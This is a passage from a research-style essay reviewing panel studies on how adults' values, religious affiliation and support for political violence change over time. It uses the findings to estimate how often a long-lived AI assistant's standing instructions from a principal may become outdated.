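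Bardi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of holding opposed values. For example, an employee who has recently come to care more about both obedience and independence will feel torn whenever the boss asks for something objectionable. After enough of these episodes, the employee will probably come to care less about one of the two values.

The scoring itself produces part of the pattern, because with centred scores a rise in one value forces a fall somewhere else. However, it doesn't determine which values fall, and those that fell were mostly on the opposite side of the circle. A more serious worry is that a passing mood could produce the same pattern. A student who feels adventurous on the day of the second questionnaire might rate stimulation higher and security lower, then return to their usual priorities within days.

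Longer studies reduce that worry. Vecchione and colleagues found the circular pattern in changes over several years, and in both German panels self-transcendence rose as self-enhancement fell. Large value changes are therefore likely to come in clusters. If a principal no longer cares about novelty, an assistant has some reason to check whether instructions based on the principal valuing independence or pleasure are also outdated.

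### Do the changes last?

Someone who answers a survey question differently the second time may have changed their mind for good, or may return to the old answer next time. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) set out two simple models of what happens between surveys in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. Sociologists use "personal culture" to mean a person's attitudes, beliefs, values and habits.

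In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

A new influence, such as a friendship or a news story, becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so its effect lasts. In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a fixed personal level:

answer now = settled level + passing influences

Passing influences can push an answer up or down, but the next answer starts from the person's settled level again. A settled person can still answer inconsistently. For example, someone with no real opinion on farm subsidies might give very different answers each time, all scattered around the same middle point.

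It takes a third survey to distinguish the two models, because both models allow a person's answer to change between the first and second. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 2 in one survey and 6 in the next. If she has updated her view, the best guess for her third answer is 6, whatever her first answer was. If she has a settled level and her answers vary around it, the two earlier answers are equally good clues to that level, and the best guess is their average, 4.

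Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent of those two answers. It is 0.5 if everyone has a settled level, and it rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

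They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of updating. For most of the rest, φ was below 0.6. The clearest exceptions concerned gay rights, which were intensely debated at the time, and public commitments such as party membership and churchgoing. Confidence in the executive branch also showed strong updating, but the president had changed, so people's answers could have changed even if their values had not.

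One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes were lasting, about half of the 257, or 129, would be expected to give the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change.

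That count is probably about half the true number, because some of the people who had really changed would be among the expected 129. If 37 people changed for good, and half of the other 220 happened to repeat their new answer, 147 people in total would have repeated it. By this estimate, 1.6% of the sample changed their minds for good within two years. If different people changed in each two-year period and nobody changed back, about a quarter of the sample would have changed their minds after 30 years. People updated their views on this question more than on most, so a typical figure would be lower, but even a very small two-year rate can matter to an assistant that lasts for decades.

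On 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating, the amount depended on age, and people aged 30 or under usually updated more. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, for example, showed lasting change up to age 30 and none after. Older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people need to think about when they are young.

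### A stricter test

Some sets of answers, such as "agree", "agree" and then "disagree", provide almost no information under the 2020 method. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) therefore fitted several versions of each model to all three answers at once and compared the versions using a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity. They tested each question separately in each of the three groups, for a total of 536 tests.

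The settled model fit better in 71% of the comparisons and the updating model in 16%, with the rest too close to call. The updating model fit better in all three groups for only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home. The gun result is some reassurance that the method can detect lasting change, since a gun stays in the home until somebody gets rid of it.

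But some people may have changed even where the settled model fits better. Splitting the data into three smaller groups makes rare changes harder to detect, and Vaisey and Kiley note that adding or removing a few people could reverse some of the results. Neither of their methods can be used to count how many people changed. Four years is also too short to detect slow change. If a person's concern for security rises by 0.03 SD a year, it rises by 0.12 SD in four years, which is hard to detect when the errors are several times as large.

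Most of the 183 questions were about attitudes and habits rather than basic values. Values are presumably at least as settled as opinions on public spending, but these studies didn't test that.

### Longer panels find lasting change

The sociologist Philipp Lersch replied to this work in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023). He used 428 measures from six panels in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. The panels ran for three to 36 years, with up to 18 surveys. His model gives each person their own starting level and a straight-line trend that may rise, fall or stay flat, with temporary ups and downs around it.

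This model did best for 297 of the 428 measures. The settled model did best for 112, the active updating model for none, and 19 were inconclusive. Lersch concludes that people continue to change in lasting ways as they move through life, although their answers also fluctuate a lot from year to year and the lasting changes are small compared with the differences between people.

He attributes the lasting change to transitions such as entering a new environment or taking on a new role. That is plausible, but Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that he didn't measure those transitions directly. His results are therefore stronger evidence that people change than that particular events cause the change.

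The straight lines can also misrepresent how people change. They suit someone who becomes a little more cautious every year, but a sudden conversion halfway through the study will look gradual. A man who stops valuing ambition at 40 and values it again at 55 may seem hardly to have changed. A short panel can produce the opposite error, because a strain that takes several years to fade can look like a lasting trend.

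### How small is "small"?

Both sides agree that lasting change is common but modest. According to Edelmann and colleagues, Lersch's figures amount to an average change of about 0.07 SD over ten years. If increases and decreases cancel out in that average, it is a poor measure of how much individuals changed.

Edelmann and colleagues tried to settle the matter by measuring change in the answers to 609 questions from seven panels. They set aside passing fluctuations and divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and lasting change within them. Lasting change accounted for 9% of the total for the median question, and ranged from close to zero to 26%. It was among the lowest for religious identity and views on gender roles, and among the highest for life satisfaction and personal finances.

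For their purpose, which is to explain why adults differ from one another, 9% is small, but the figure is misleading for anyone who wants to know how much one person will change. Suppose a panel surveys people five times at equal intervals, and everyone moves in a straight line to a final position unrelated to where they began. By the end, they would resemble their former selves no more than strangers do. But change would account for only a third of the total variation, because everyone spends most of the study between the two positions.

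On the same assumptions, a share of 9% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 between people's true positions at the start and the end. By the usual formula, about 23% of people would have moved more than 1 SD. This is only an illustration, because the panels differ in length and number of surveys, but it shows that individuals can change a good deal even when the share of variance is small. Edelmann and colleagues warn that their measure can't tell many small changes from a few large ones.

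They also compared results for the same question with and without each person's last survey. With few exceptions, the longer period showed more change, as one would expect if at least some change builds up over time.

Most of the movement in the Dutch values from one survey to the next was temporary, but a smaller part of it lasted. This pattern fits neither of the original models. Under pure updating, the correlation between surveys would have fallen much further in 12 years than it did. With purely settled levels, it would have stayed at about 0.53, but it fell to 0.44.

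For a long-lived assistant, the most important unknown is how much people's values change after the first 12 years. If true stability is 0.80 at 12 years and then levels off, about 11% of people will have moved more than 1 SD on a given value after 30 years. If change instead continues at the same rate, about 28% will have. No study has yet followed Schwartz's values in the same adults for long enough to show which of these happens.

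### Are values more stable than traits?

There is no good evidence that values and personality traits differ in how long they last. Raw correlations are much lower for values, at 0.44 over 12 years in the Dutch data, compared with 0.72 over 20 years for neuroticism in the American panel. Most of that gap reflects the quality of the questionnaires. After correcting for measurement error, the Dutch values have a 12-year stability of 0.80 to 0.83. That falls between two estimates for traits over the same period, about 0.89 for American neuroticism and about 0.71 for the German traits that Replication Index analyzed.

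The Dutch and German corrections for error differ slightly, which matters most for the German traits. The Dutch correction treats nearly all change within a year as error, while the German estimate counts some of it as real. Correcting the German traits the Dutch way would raise their stability to about 0.77 and lower the chance of a shift of more than 1 SD from 19% to 14%. The comparable chance for Dutch values is 9% to 12%, so most of the gap between the German traits and the Dutch values would disappear.

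Values look less stable when retests over a few weeks are used to estimate how reliable the measure is. Bardi and colleagues cite typical correlations of about 0.90 after a month and 0.60 after two years. Taking the one-month figure as the reliability implies a true stability of only 0.67 after two years, lower than the Dutch estimate for 12 years. Both results can be right if some influences on people's values, such as a hard year at work, last for months and then fade. Values are quite stable if these temporary shifts are excluded, and fairly changeable if they count as real change. Excluding them makes more sense for standing instructions meant to last decades.

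Short scales limit all of these comparisons, because correcting a group's correlation for random error doesn't broaden what a scale covers. The Dutch study's only item for stimulation, "an exciting life", covers a small part of what Schwartz means by it, and the German trait test had just three items per trait. Narrow traits change more than broad ones, and the same may be true of values. If so, short scales exaggerate how much people's values change, even after correction.

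A fairer test would compare traits and values in the same people over the same years, with scales of equal length. The Dutch panel collects data on both.

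## How often adults change religion, and what conversion changes

About a third of Americans have left the religion they grew up with, most of them before they turned 30. An American who sets up an assistant at 30 has roughly a 7% to 25% chance of really changing religion by 60, and perhaps a quarter of those changes would remove the reason for an instruction they gave the assistant earlier. Conversion seems to change people's values and habits more than their personality traits, though their values change less than converts tend to describe.

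### Label, belief and conversion

Surveys of religious switching mix three different events, the simplest of which is a change of label. A man who goes to Mass at Christmas and half believes in God might call himself Catholic one year and say he has no religion the next, and an assistant wouldn't need to change anything it does for him.

Belief can also fade or grow over many years, whether or not a person changes religious affiliation. Many members of Finland's state church believe rather little, a pattern that Reini, Kolk and Saarela (2025), in *Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood*, call "belonging without believing". A Finn who slowly stops believing but remains a church member does not appear in the population register as having switched. She may still have lost her reason for telling an assistant to send money to missionaries every month.

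Conversion in the full sense is a sudden or gradual process that radically transforms the self, according to the classic definitions that Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) review. The best-known example is Saul on the road to Damascus. Someone who becomes an Orthodox Jew at 40 may change what they eat, who their friends are and what they do every Saturday. Losing a strict faith can be just as disruptive.

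### How many Americans have switched, and when

The best American figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) compared the current religion reported by 36,908 adults with the one they grew up in. Of these adults, 35% had switched, 56% still had their childhood religion, and 9% had never had one. The largest group of switchers, 20% of all adults, had gone from a religion to none. The study didn't count moving from Methodist to Baptist, or from atheist to agnostic, as switching.

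In a follow-up survey, Alper and colleagues asked 2,476 switchers how old they were at the time.

| Age at switching | Share of switchers |
|---|---|
| 12 or younger | 17% |
| 13 to 17 | 29% |
| 18 to 29 | 39% |
| 30 to 49 | 11% |
| 50 or older | 3% |

Of the adults who had switched religion, 85% did so before 30 and 14% later, while 1% gave no answer. Since 35% of all adults have switched, about 5% of all adults have switched at 30 or later. That slightly understates the chance of switching after 30, because the survey included people under 30. If they make up a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else is about 6%. Adults over 30 have lived an average of roughly 24 years since their 30th birthday, so the rate is about 0.25% a year, or 7% between 30 and 60.

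Nearly half of the switching happened before age 18, so dividing the 35% by the average adult's age, about 48, overstates the yearly rate for people over 30. It gives 0.7% a year, which is nearly three times too high.

The 7% figure is probably too low, because Pew asked people who grew up in a religion when they stopped identifying with it, and so recorded at most one change per person. A woman who left the Catholic Church at 19 and became a Baptist at 45 counts only as having switched at 19, and a man who left at 35 and returned at 50 doesn't count as having switched at all.

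Lifetime totals also combine generations that behaved differently. Among Americans who grew up in a religion, 26% of those aged 65 and older no longer identify with it, compared with 45% of those under 30, even though the younger group has had far less time to leave. Today's young adults may also switch more often after 30 than their grandparents did, but it is too early to know.

Recall is another weakness. Before asking about switching, Pew read people's earlier answers back to them and asked whether they were right. About 5% said their recorded present religion was wrong, and about 5% said the same of their childhood religion. Some of the first group may have changed religion since the earlier survey, but that can't explain the corrections to childhood religion.

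Switching is much more common in some countries than in others. In a 36-country study Pew published in March 2025, half of South Korean adults no longer had their childhood religion, compared with 36% in the Netherlands, 28% in the United States and 21% in Brazil. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% had kept theirs. The American figure is below 35% partly because this study treated all Christians as one group, so it didn't count a Catholic who became a Protestant as having switched. An estimate based on Americans would be far too high for a principal in Nigeria.

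### What happens when researchers ask the same people again

Panel studies record the same adults' religion several times, so they don't depend on memory. They at first seem to show far more switching than the lifetime totals.

| Panel | Time between interviews | Change counted | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Faith Matters | 1 year | Into or out of "no religion" | 9.4% |
| United States, General Social Survey | 2 years | Into or out of "no religion" | 10.4% |
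| United States, election study | 2 to 4 years | Into or out of "no religion" | 9.7% |
| New Zealand | 2 years | Into or out of having a religion | 12.3% |
| United States, Cooperative Congressional Election Study | 4 years | Any change of label, including atheist to agnostic | 18.9% |

The first three rows come from *Secular and Liminal* (Lim, MacGregor and Putnam, 2010). The New Zealand figure comes from *Faith after an Earthquake*. Of the 3,745 people in that study, 214 gained a religion and 248 lost one. The last row comes from *Plenty of the ‘Nones’ Actually Head Back to Church*, a 2018 Christianity Today article by the political scientist Ryan Burge.

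The share of Americans who had moved into or out of religion was 9.4% after one year and, as with the Dutch values, hardly higher after two. It should have roughly doubled if that many people really changed every year, which suggests that most of them were wavering between two answers.

Lim and colleagues tested this by checking whether anything else had changed. Only 15% of people who moved from "nothing in particular" to a religion between 2006 and 2007 reported any change in their beliefs or practices over the past year, as did 8% of those who moved the other way. Of everyone who changed in either direction, only 4% gave more religious answers on all three main measures (churchgoing and the importance of religion to their daily life and to their identity) in the year they named a religion. Lim and colleagues call people who changed in either direction "liminal", meaning halfway in and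 halfway out of a religion, and think that true switchers are probably much less than 10% of the group.

That gives a ceiling of 0.94% of adults a year (10% of 9.4%), or about 25% over 30 years if different people switch each year. The true figure should be well below this, although the calculation leaves out people who go from one religion to another. The Pew figures gave 7%, so the two methods put the chance of a real change between the ages of 30 and 60 at 7% to 25%. The lower half of that range is more likely, since the panel included young adults, who switch most.

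Many people who change their answer about their religion later change it back. *Religious Ambivalence, Liminality, and the Increase of No Religious Preference* used three interviews per person and estimated that about 20% of Americans were liminal, or between having a religion and having none, from 2006 to 2014. Over one year in the Faith Matters survey, the share with no religion fell only from 15.4% to 14.9%, because almost as many people started reporting no religion as stopped.

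Some religious labels are more stable than others. In Burge's data, about 10% of Protestants, Catholics and Jews had a different label after four years, compared with 42% of people who were "nothing in particular" and 48% of agnostics. Most of the agnostics who moved became atheists or "nothing in particular", and only 4.5% of all agnostics became Protestant or Catholic. People who were "nothing in particular" split more evenly, with about 17% becoming Protestant or Catholic and 20% becoming atheist or agnostic. An assistant shouldn't read much into its principal's move from "agnostic" to "nothing in particular", but a lifelong Catholic who says they have left the Church is describing a less common change.

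Stricter definitions produce much lower rates. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, identified 181 people who converted to Christianity and 450 who left it over 11 yearly surveys of a Dutch panel, together about 3% of its roughly 20,000 adults. The share would be higher among people who answered every year, because many members of such panels take part for only a few years.

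### Do converts' traits and values change?

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded in their review, *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, that conversion leaves people's basic traits mostly unchanged but can transform their goals, values, attitudes and sense of who they are. Researchers still repeat this conclusion, but testing it properly requires measurements from before the conversion, which few studies had in 1999.

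*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) followed 455 Chinese adults, mostly from Hong Kong and Macau, who were not Protestants when the study began. Three years later, 46 had become Protestants. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had remained non-Christians, matched for sex, age, education and household income. The average age was about 24.

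The next table shows where the converts changed differently from the other two groups. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in people's changes that group membership accounts for.

| Measure | What happened to the converts | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Fell more than in the other groups | 0.069 |
| Tradition | Rose | 0.057 |
| Belief that religion is good for people | Rose | 0.046 |
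| Achievement | Fell more than in the other groups | 0.040 |
| Anxiety | Fell more than in the other groups | 0.039 |
| Benevolence | Rose, while it fell in the other groups | 0.038 |
| Conformity | Fell | 0.035 |
| Power | Changed little, while it rose among non-Christians | 0.035 |
| Each of the Big Five | No detectable difference | |

An effect of 0.035 to 0.057 is small partly because only a fifth of the sample had converted. If the two comparison groups had changed alike, an effect of this size would mean that the average convert moved about half an SD further than those groups did. By the earlier formula, with a true stability of 0.8, an average shift of half an SD doubles the chance of moving more than 1 SD on that value, from 11% to about 22%.

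The fall in conformity is odd, because Christians usually score higher on it than other people and it is next to tradition on Schwartz's circle. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a secular society takes some willingness to defy the people around you, and that conformity may recover later. Their explanation is a guess, and with only 46 converts the result could be due to chance.

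The small sample also weakens the contrast between traits and values. The study had a good chance of detecting a change in a trait only if it was nearly as large as the changes in values. So the results fit the 1999 summary, but they also fit the possibility that conversion changed traits only a little less than values. The tradition scale was also unreliable. Its Cronbach's alpha was only 0.35, which means its items barely correlated with one another.

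Larger panels do show small, inconsistent changes in traits. In the Dutch study, converts became slightly less emotionally stable, less extraverted and less agreeable around the time they converted. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used nine years of data from New Zealand and, according to a summary on the religion website Patheos, found that people became more conscientious, more neurotic and more honest and humble after converting. The two studies agree only that converts become a little more anxious or moody, whereas the Hong Kong converts reported a sharp fall in stress and anxiety.

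Converts, however, remember their personalities improving. *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011) asked 60 Slovak converts, and people close to them, to rate what the converts were like now and what they had been like before. Hui and colleagues report that the ratings showed gains in emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The first three are the traits that declined slightly in the Dutch panel. Converts often learn to tell their story as one of rescue from a worse life, which may lead them to remember that life as worse than it was.

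Conduct can change before belief. In the Dutch panel, people prayed more and went to more services as they approached conversion, but their belief in God didn't rise. In *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity*, Lenhausen, Schwaba and colleagues (2023) used 11 years of data on more than 12,000 Dutch people to test whether a change in someone's personality tends to come before or after a change in their religiosity. They found such links only between belief in God and two traits, agreeableness and extraversion.

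The 1999 summary has mostly held up. Converts' traits change little, but their religious habits change a lot. The evidence on values is encouraging but limited, and most of it comes from young Chinese adults in their first three years as Christians. Hardly anyone has measured converts' particular goals before and after conversion, although those goals matter most to an assistant that carries out converts' instructions.

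### Leaving religion is not conversion in reverse

In the Hong Kong study, neither traits nor values at the start predicted who would convert, so the differences in values seem to have appeared during or after conversion. By contrast, *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians’ Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness* found that Christians who already cared more about self-direction, stimulation and power were more likely to give up their faith later. An assistant might therefore have more warning that a principal was about to leave a religion than that one was about to join.

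In New Zealand, people became less agreeable before they left religion. A group of 450 Dutch people who left religion also became less agreeable, as well as less conscientious and less open, around the time they left. Their religious belief and practice declined before, during and after leaving, so they stopped identifying as religious partway through a longer decline. All the trait changes were small, and the leavers' average well-being stayed about the same.

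That average may hide large differences between people. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a before-and-after study of people who left Protestant Christianity, in which about half felt better afterwards and about half felt worse. The researchers warned against theories that everyone who leaves a faith changes in the same way.

Religious change often comes at a bad time. Reini and colleagues studied sick leave for mental disorders in Finnish registers covering 1.06 million young adults. Compared with Lutherans who hadn't switched, people who had left the Lutheran church for no religion were 54% more likely to start such leave, and those who had joined another religion were more than twice as likely. Comparing siblings and adjusting for differences such as education reduced these increases to 39% and 72%. Sick leave rose more steeply before the switch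 than after it, so leaving the church can't be the whole cause. When a principal's religion and health change together, it may be worth waiting a few months before rewriting instructions that are hard to undo.

### Sudden conversions

Some people seem to change overnight. William James collected first-hand accounts of conversion for *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). *Defining Transformative Experiences* explains that he distinguished conversions that people build up gradually from those that can come abruptly.

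One of William James's cases of abrupt conversion was Alphonse Ratisbonne, a Frenchman from a Jewish family who had no religion and resented his older brother for becoming a Catholic priest. In January 1842, while waiting for an acquaintance in a church in Rome, he had a vision of the Virgin Mary and came out wanting to be baptized. He broke off his engagement and later became a priest himself. Many instructions he might have left in 1841 would have been useless after his conversion. But the change had some lead-up, because a Catholic friend had already persuaded him to wear a religious medal and copy out a prayer.

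James also included a sudden loss of faith. The French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy described a December night in his student days when he paced his room, followed his doubts to the end and realized he had already stopped believing in the religion he grew up with. Teenagers interviewed for *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* described a slower and more frightening process. One was terrified that leaving the Church meant going to hell.

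The best-known modern collection is *Quantum Change* (2001), by the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca. They interviewed 55 people, most of whom had responded to a newspaper story in Albuquerque, New Mexico, seeking people who had been suddenly transformed. The psychologists asked them to rank their values as they had been before the experience and as they were now. The men put wealth, adventure and achievement at the top of their old lists, and spirituality, personal peace and family at the top of their new ones. Such a change would easily meet the threshold that a person's new value ranking no longer resembles the old one.

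These accounts show that a person's priorities can be overturned quickly, or at least that people can sincerely believe theirs were. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people in Albuquerque had a similar experience that faded within a month and so didn't reply. The old rankings also come from memory, so they carry the same risk of exaggeration as the Slovak ratings.

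Feeling transformed is fairly common in the right setting. *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents attending Young Life* (2014) found that 33% of teenagers at an American Christian summer camp reported a religious transformation there. A year later, these teenagers had improved more than the others on a set of measures that included patience and gratitude, though they had changed far less than Ratisbonne did.

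### How many switches would undo an instruction?

A change of religion matters most to an assistant when it reverses a commitment behind a person's instructions. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness of 30 tells an assistant to make sure doctors never give them a blood transfusion. If they leave the faith at 45 and forget to cancel the instruction, following it could kill them. A Lutheran who never goes to church may have no such instruction to cancel when they leave the church and stop paying church tax.

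No study has counted such cases, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. One starting point is a Pew survey in which 46% of people who had left their childhood religion said that no longer believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason. Another reason, which 38% gave, was that religion wasn't important in their lives. People could give both reasons, but those who gave only the second probably had little commitment to reverse.

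The calculation takes three assumptions:

- People who stopped believing had once held a commitment that they then reversed.
- Those who switch after 30 have the same reasons as switchers in general, most of whom were younger.
- Half of those with a reversed commitment had given an instruction that depended on it. This is a guess with no data behind it.

On these assumptions, about 23% of switches (46% × 50%) would undo the reason for an instruction. The share would be 9% if only one in five people had given such an instruction, and 46% if everyone had. If an American principal has a 7% to 25% chance of switching between the ages of 30 and 60, the chance of a switch that undoes the reason for an instruction is about 2% to 6% over those years.

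If the principal is already known to have given religious instructions, the third assumption is no longer needed and the range becomes 3% to 12%, though people devout enough to give such instructions may also be less likely than average to leave their religion. For a non-religious principal, the main risk is conversion. Only 26% of Americans who grew up without a religion have one now, and Pew didn't ask what, if anything, they had to give up.

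These figures also leave out people who lose their faith without changing their label. In the Faith Matters survey, just under 10% of Americans reported some change in their religious beliefs or practices within a single year, and most must have kept the same label. Many of these uncounted changes were probably small or temporary, but some would eventually undo an instruction.

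## How often people radicalize, and how often they turn back

Very few adults in peaceful countries ever take part in political violence. Official counts from Britain and Germany suggest that over 30 years, between about one in 7,000 and one in 450 adults would take part in it or join a violent movement. Approval of such violence is far more common, and it rises and falls from year to year.

### Why attitudes and acts need separate rates

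Radicalization means coming to hold attitudes that justify violence for a cause. Taking part in violence is separate and much rarer. Someone may say in a survey that attacks on politicians are sometimes justified but never act on that view, because they wouldn't know how to begin or because their friends would be horrified.

Helbling, Jungkunz and Osenbrügge (2025), in *A comparison of individual needs and support of violence*, surveyed about 6,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the Netherlands. Roughly 3% to 6% held extremist attitudes, meaning that they opposed the constitutional democratic state, but not necessarily that they supported violence. The paper also cites a study of young people in which 2.6% of left-wing extremists and 4.4% of right-wing extremists had committed political violence in the past year.

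The two rates matter to an assistant in different ways. A principal who comes to approve of violence may want to donate to different causes, even if they never join a group. A principal who takes part in violence may ask for help with a crime, which an assistant should refuse no matter who asks.

### Zürich between 17 and 20

Few studies have asked the same people about violent extremism more than once. *Understanding Changes in Violent Extremist Attitudes During the Transition to Early Adulthood* (Nivette, Echelmeyer and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 910 young people in Zürich at 17 and 20. They responded to four statements, including that violence is sometimes necessary to fight great injustice and that it is all right to support groups that use it. Average support fell from 1.80 to 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 4.

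| | Fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in score | 51.0% | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| Change that passed the Reliable Change Index | 5.3% | 93.2% | 1.4% |

The second row makes attitudes look steadier than they were. The researchers used the correlation between scores at 17 and 20 as the questionnaire's reliability. It was only 0.42, so a score had to move by more than 1.4 points to count as a reliable change. Using the questionnaire's Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 instead would have lowered the cut-off to about 0.8 points. A bell curve with the published averages and spreads suggests that roughly 17% would then have fallen reliably and 5% risen. The true shares probably lie in between, because a retest after three years hides some real change and alpha tends to exaggerate it.

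The few people who passed the stricter test had changed a great deal. Average support for violence rose from 1.44 to 3.15 among 13 people, who went from rejecting violence to backing it, and fell from 2.95 to 1.24 among 48 people. Both changes are reversals of a commitment, the third threshold for a changed principal. Nearly four times as many people turned away from violence as turned towards it.

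People supported violence more at the age when they had less self-control, handled conflict less well and had friends who disapproved less of violence. Break-ups, failures at school or work, contact with the police and being a victim of crime made no measurable difference. Everything the researchers measured accounted for only 14% of the change within individuals. Because the survey asked about friends and attitudes at the same time, it can't show whether teenagers took on their friends' views or chose friends who already shared theirs.

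Nivette and colleagues probably undercount supporters of violence, because people who dropped out of the study after age 17 had supported it slightly more than those who stayed. Their results also cover an age when crime usually declines. Support for violence may decline then for the same reasons, but a 30-year-old principal is already past that age.

### What American adults say

The University of California, Davis, has surveyed a panel of American adults about political violence every year since 2022. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 8,248 people who answered in the fourth year. Respondents read a list of political aims, such as stopping voter fraud or protecting the environment, and judged whether force or violence was never, sometimes, usually or always justified to advance each one. The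 next table shows how many chose "usually" or "always" for at least one aim.

| Year | List of 17 aims | List of 20 aims |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32.8% | |
| 2023 | 25.3% | |
| 2024 | 26.2% | 32.3% |
| 2025 | | 35.6% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 in the first column come from *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*. The two columns can't be combined into a single trend because, in 2024, switching to the longer list raised the share by six percentage points, more than the share rose over the following year.

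Most people who accept violence for some aim don't accept it in general. Only 2.5% said in 2025 that it was usually or always justified "in general". The most widely accepted aims were stopping illegal immigration (14.3%) and stopping police violence (13.2%), followed by reinforcing the police and protecting the rights of animals (11.9% each). The survey defined violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, so someone who thinks police officers may wrestle a suspect to the ground could count as a supporter of political violence. This makes the 35.6% figure a poor estimate of how many Americans are radical.

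Willingness to take part was rare and did not rise significantly.

| Very or completely willing to | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage property | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Threaten or intimidate a person | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Injure a person | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Kill a person | 2.0% | 1.8% |

One result seems to contradict this. Average scores for willingness to use violence, alone or in a group, rose by about 0.06 points. But the survey asked these questions only of people who had said violence was at least sometimes justified for some aim, and the published averages can be reproduced only by counting everyone else as zero. The share of people not asked fell from 27.0% to 22.3%. Answering "not willing" scores 1, so this fall would by itself raise the average by about 0.05. Almost all of the increase could therefore have come from people who were unwilling in both years.

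Some opinions also depend on who holds power. In 2024, 4.6% of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified to return Donald Trump to the White House that year. In 2025, with Trump in office, 12.6% thought it was usually or always justified to remove him. Strong Democrats became more accepting of violence for 17 of the 20 aims the survey asked about, while Republicans in Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement became more accepting for four aims and less accepting for three. Those Republicans were still more likely than strong Democrats to accept violence for at least one aim in 2025 (52.2% versus 32.1%).

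### How many individuals moved

Wintemute and colleagues don't report how many of the Americans who were willing to damage property in 2024 were still willing in 2025, which would be the study's most useful number for an assistant. They warn that individual changes could cancel out in their totals, so the people willing in each year may be the same or almost entirely different.

Even that number would need correcting for mistaken answers. Suppose 2% of adults are truly willing and never waver, and a different 1% tick the wrong box each year. About 3% will seem willing in any one survey, but only about two-thirds of them will seem willing again the next year, although nobody has changed.

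The best available figures on individuals come from the panel's first two years. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and change in support for political violence*, combined each person's answers to 35 questions into one score. Among 9,385 people, support fell for 19.9%, rose for 14.2% and stayed the same for 65.9%. The researchers formed these groups by clustering similar scores. This method doesn't test whether a change is larger than error alone would produce, so some of the changes are probably noise.

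The same study covered 18 events of the past year, including a new child, a better job, a serious illness and an arrest. Many were chosen because former members of violent groups had mentioned them as reasons for leaving. After adjustment for people's backgrounds and the other events, only two were associated with a measurable change in support. Support fell slightly among people whose finances had improved (by 0.07 more than among others) and rose slightly among people who had given up on politics (by 0.09).

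Both effects are tiny. The researchers suggest that a change matters once it reaches about 0.6, which for an increase means moving up one step on roughly one question in four. They tested 18 events, so one of the two results could easily be due to chance. Among people who had accepted violence for at least one aim in 2022, no single event made a measurable difference.

A much larger effect appeared among the 1,105 people who had strongly approved of an extremist organization or movement. Those who said their political beliefs had "changed a lot" reduced their support for violence by 0.53 more than the rest. This is partly circular, because support for political violence is itself a political belief. Still, the result suggests that extremists whose support for violence falls often know that their politics have changed, so an assistant could ask them about it.

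People who say they would fight can also be open to persuasion. Wintemute, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024*, found that 3.7% of adults thought it very or extremely likely that they would fight if a civil war broke out. Of these, 44.5% said they would probably stay out if their family urged them to, and between 23% and 31% said the same of friends, religious leaders, public figures or the media. Nobody knows how they would act in a real war, but a commitment that their family could talk them out of is a weak reason for an assistant to rewrite its instructions.

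### Joining a violent movement

Governments rarely publish the number of adults who join a violent movement for the first time. Nearby official figures can give a rough idea.

| Count | People | Per million adults |
|---|---|---|
| People from Britain who travelled to the conflict in Syria | About 900 | 18, over several years |
| People charged over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 | About 1,580 by early 2025 | 6, for one day |
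| Terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain, 2024 | 248 | 5 a year |
| Left- and right-wing extremists whom German domestic intelligence classed as oriented towards violence, 2023 | About 25,700 | 370 at one time |

If every British arrest involved a different person, about 140 adults per million, or one in 7,000, would be arrested over 30 years. The German figure is a count of current members, so to estimate how many people join, we have to guess how long they stay. If they stay ten years on average, about 37 adults per million join each year, or one in 900 over 30 years. If they stay five years, it is one in 450.

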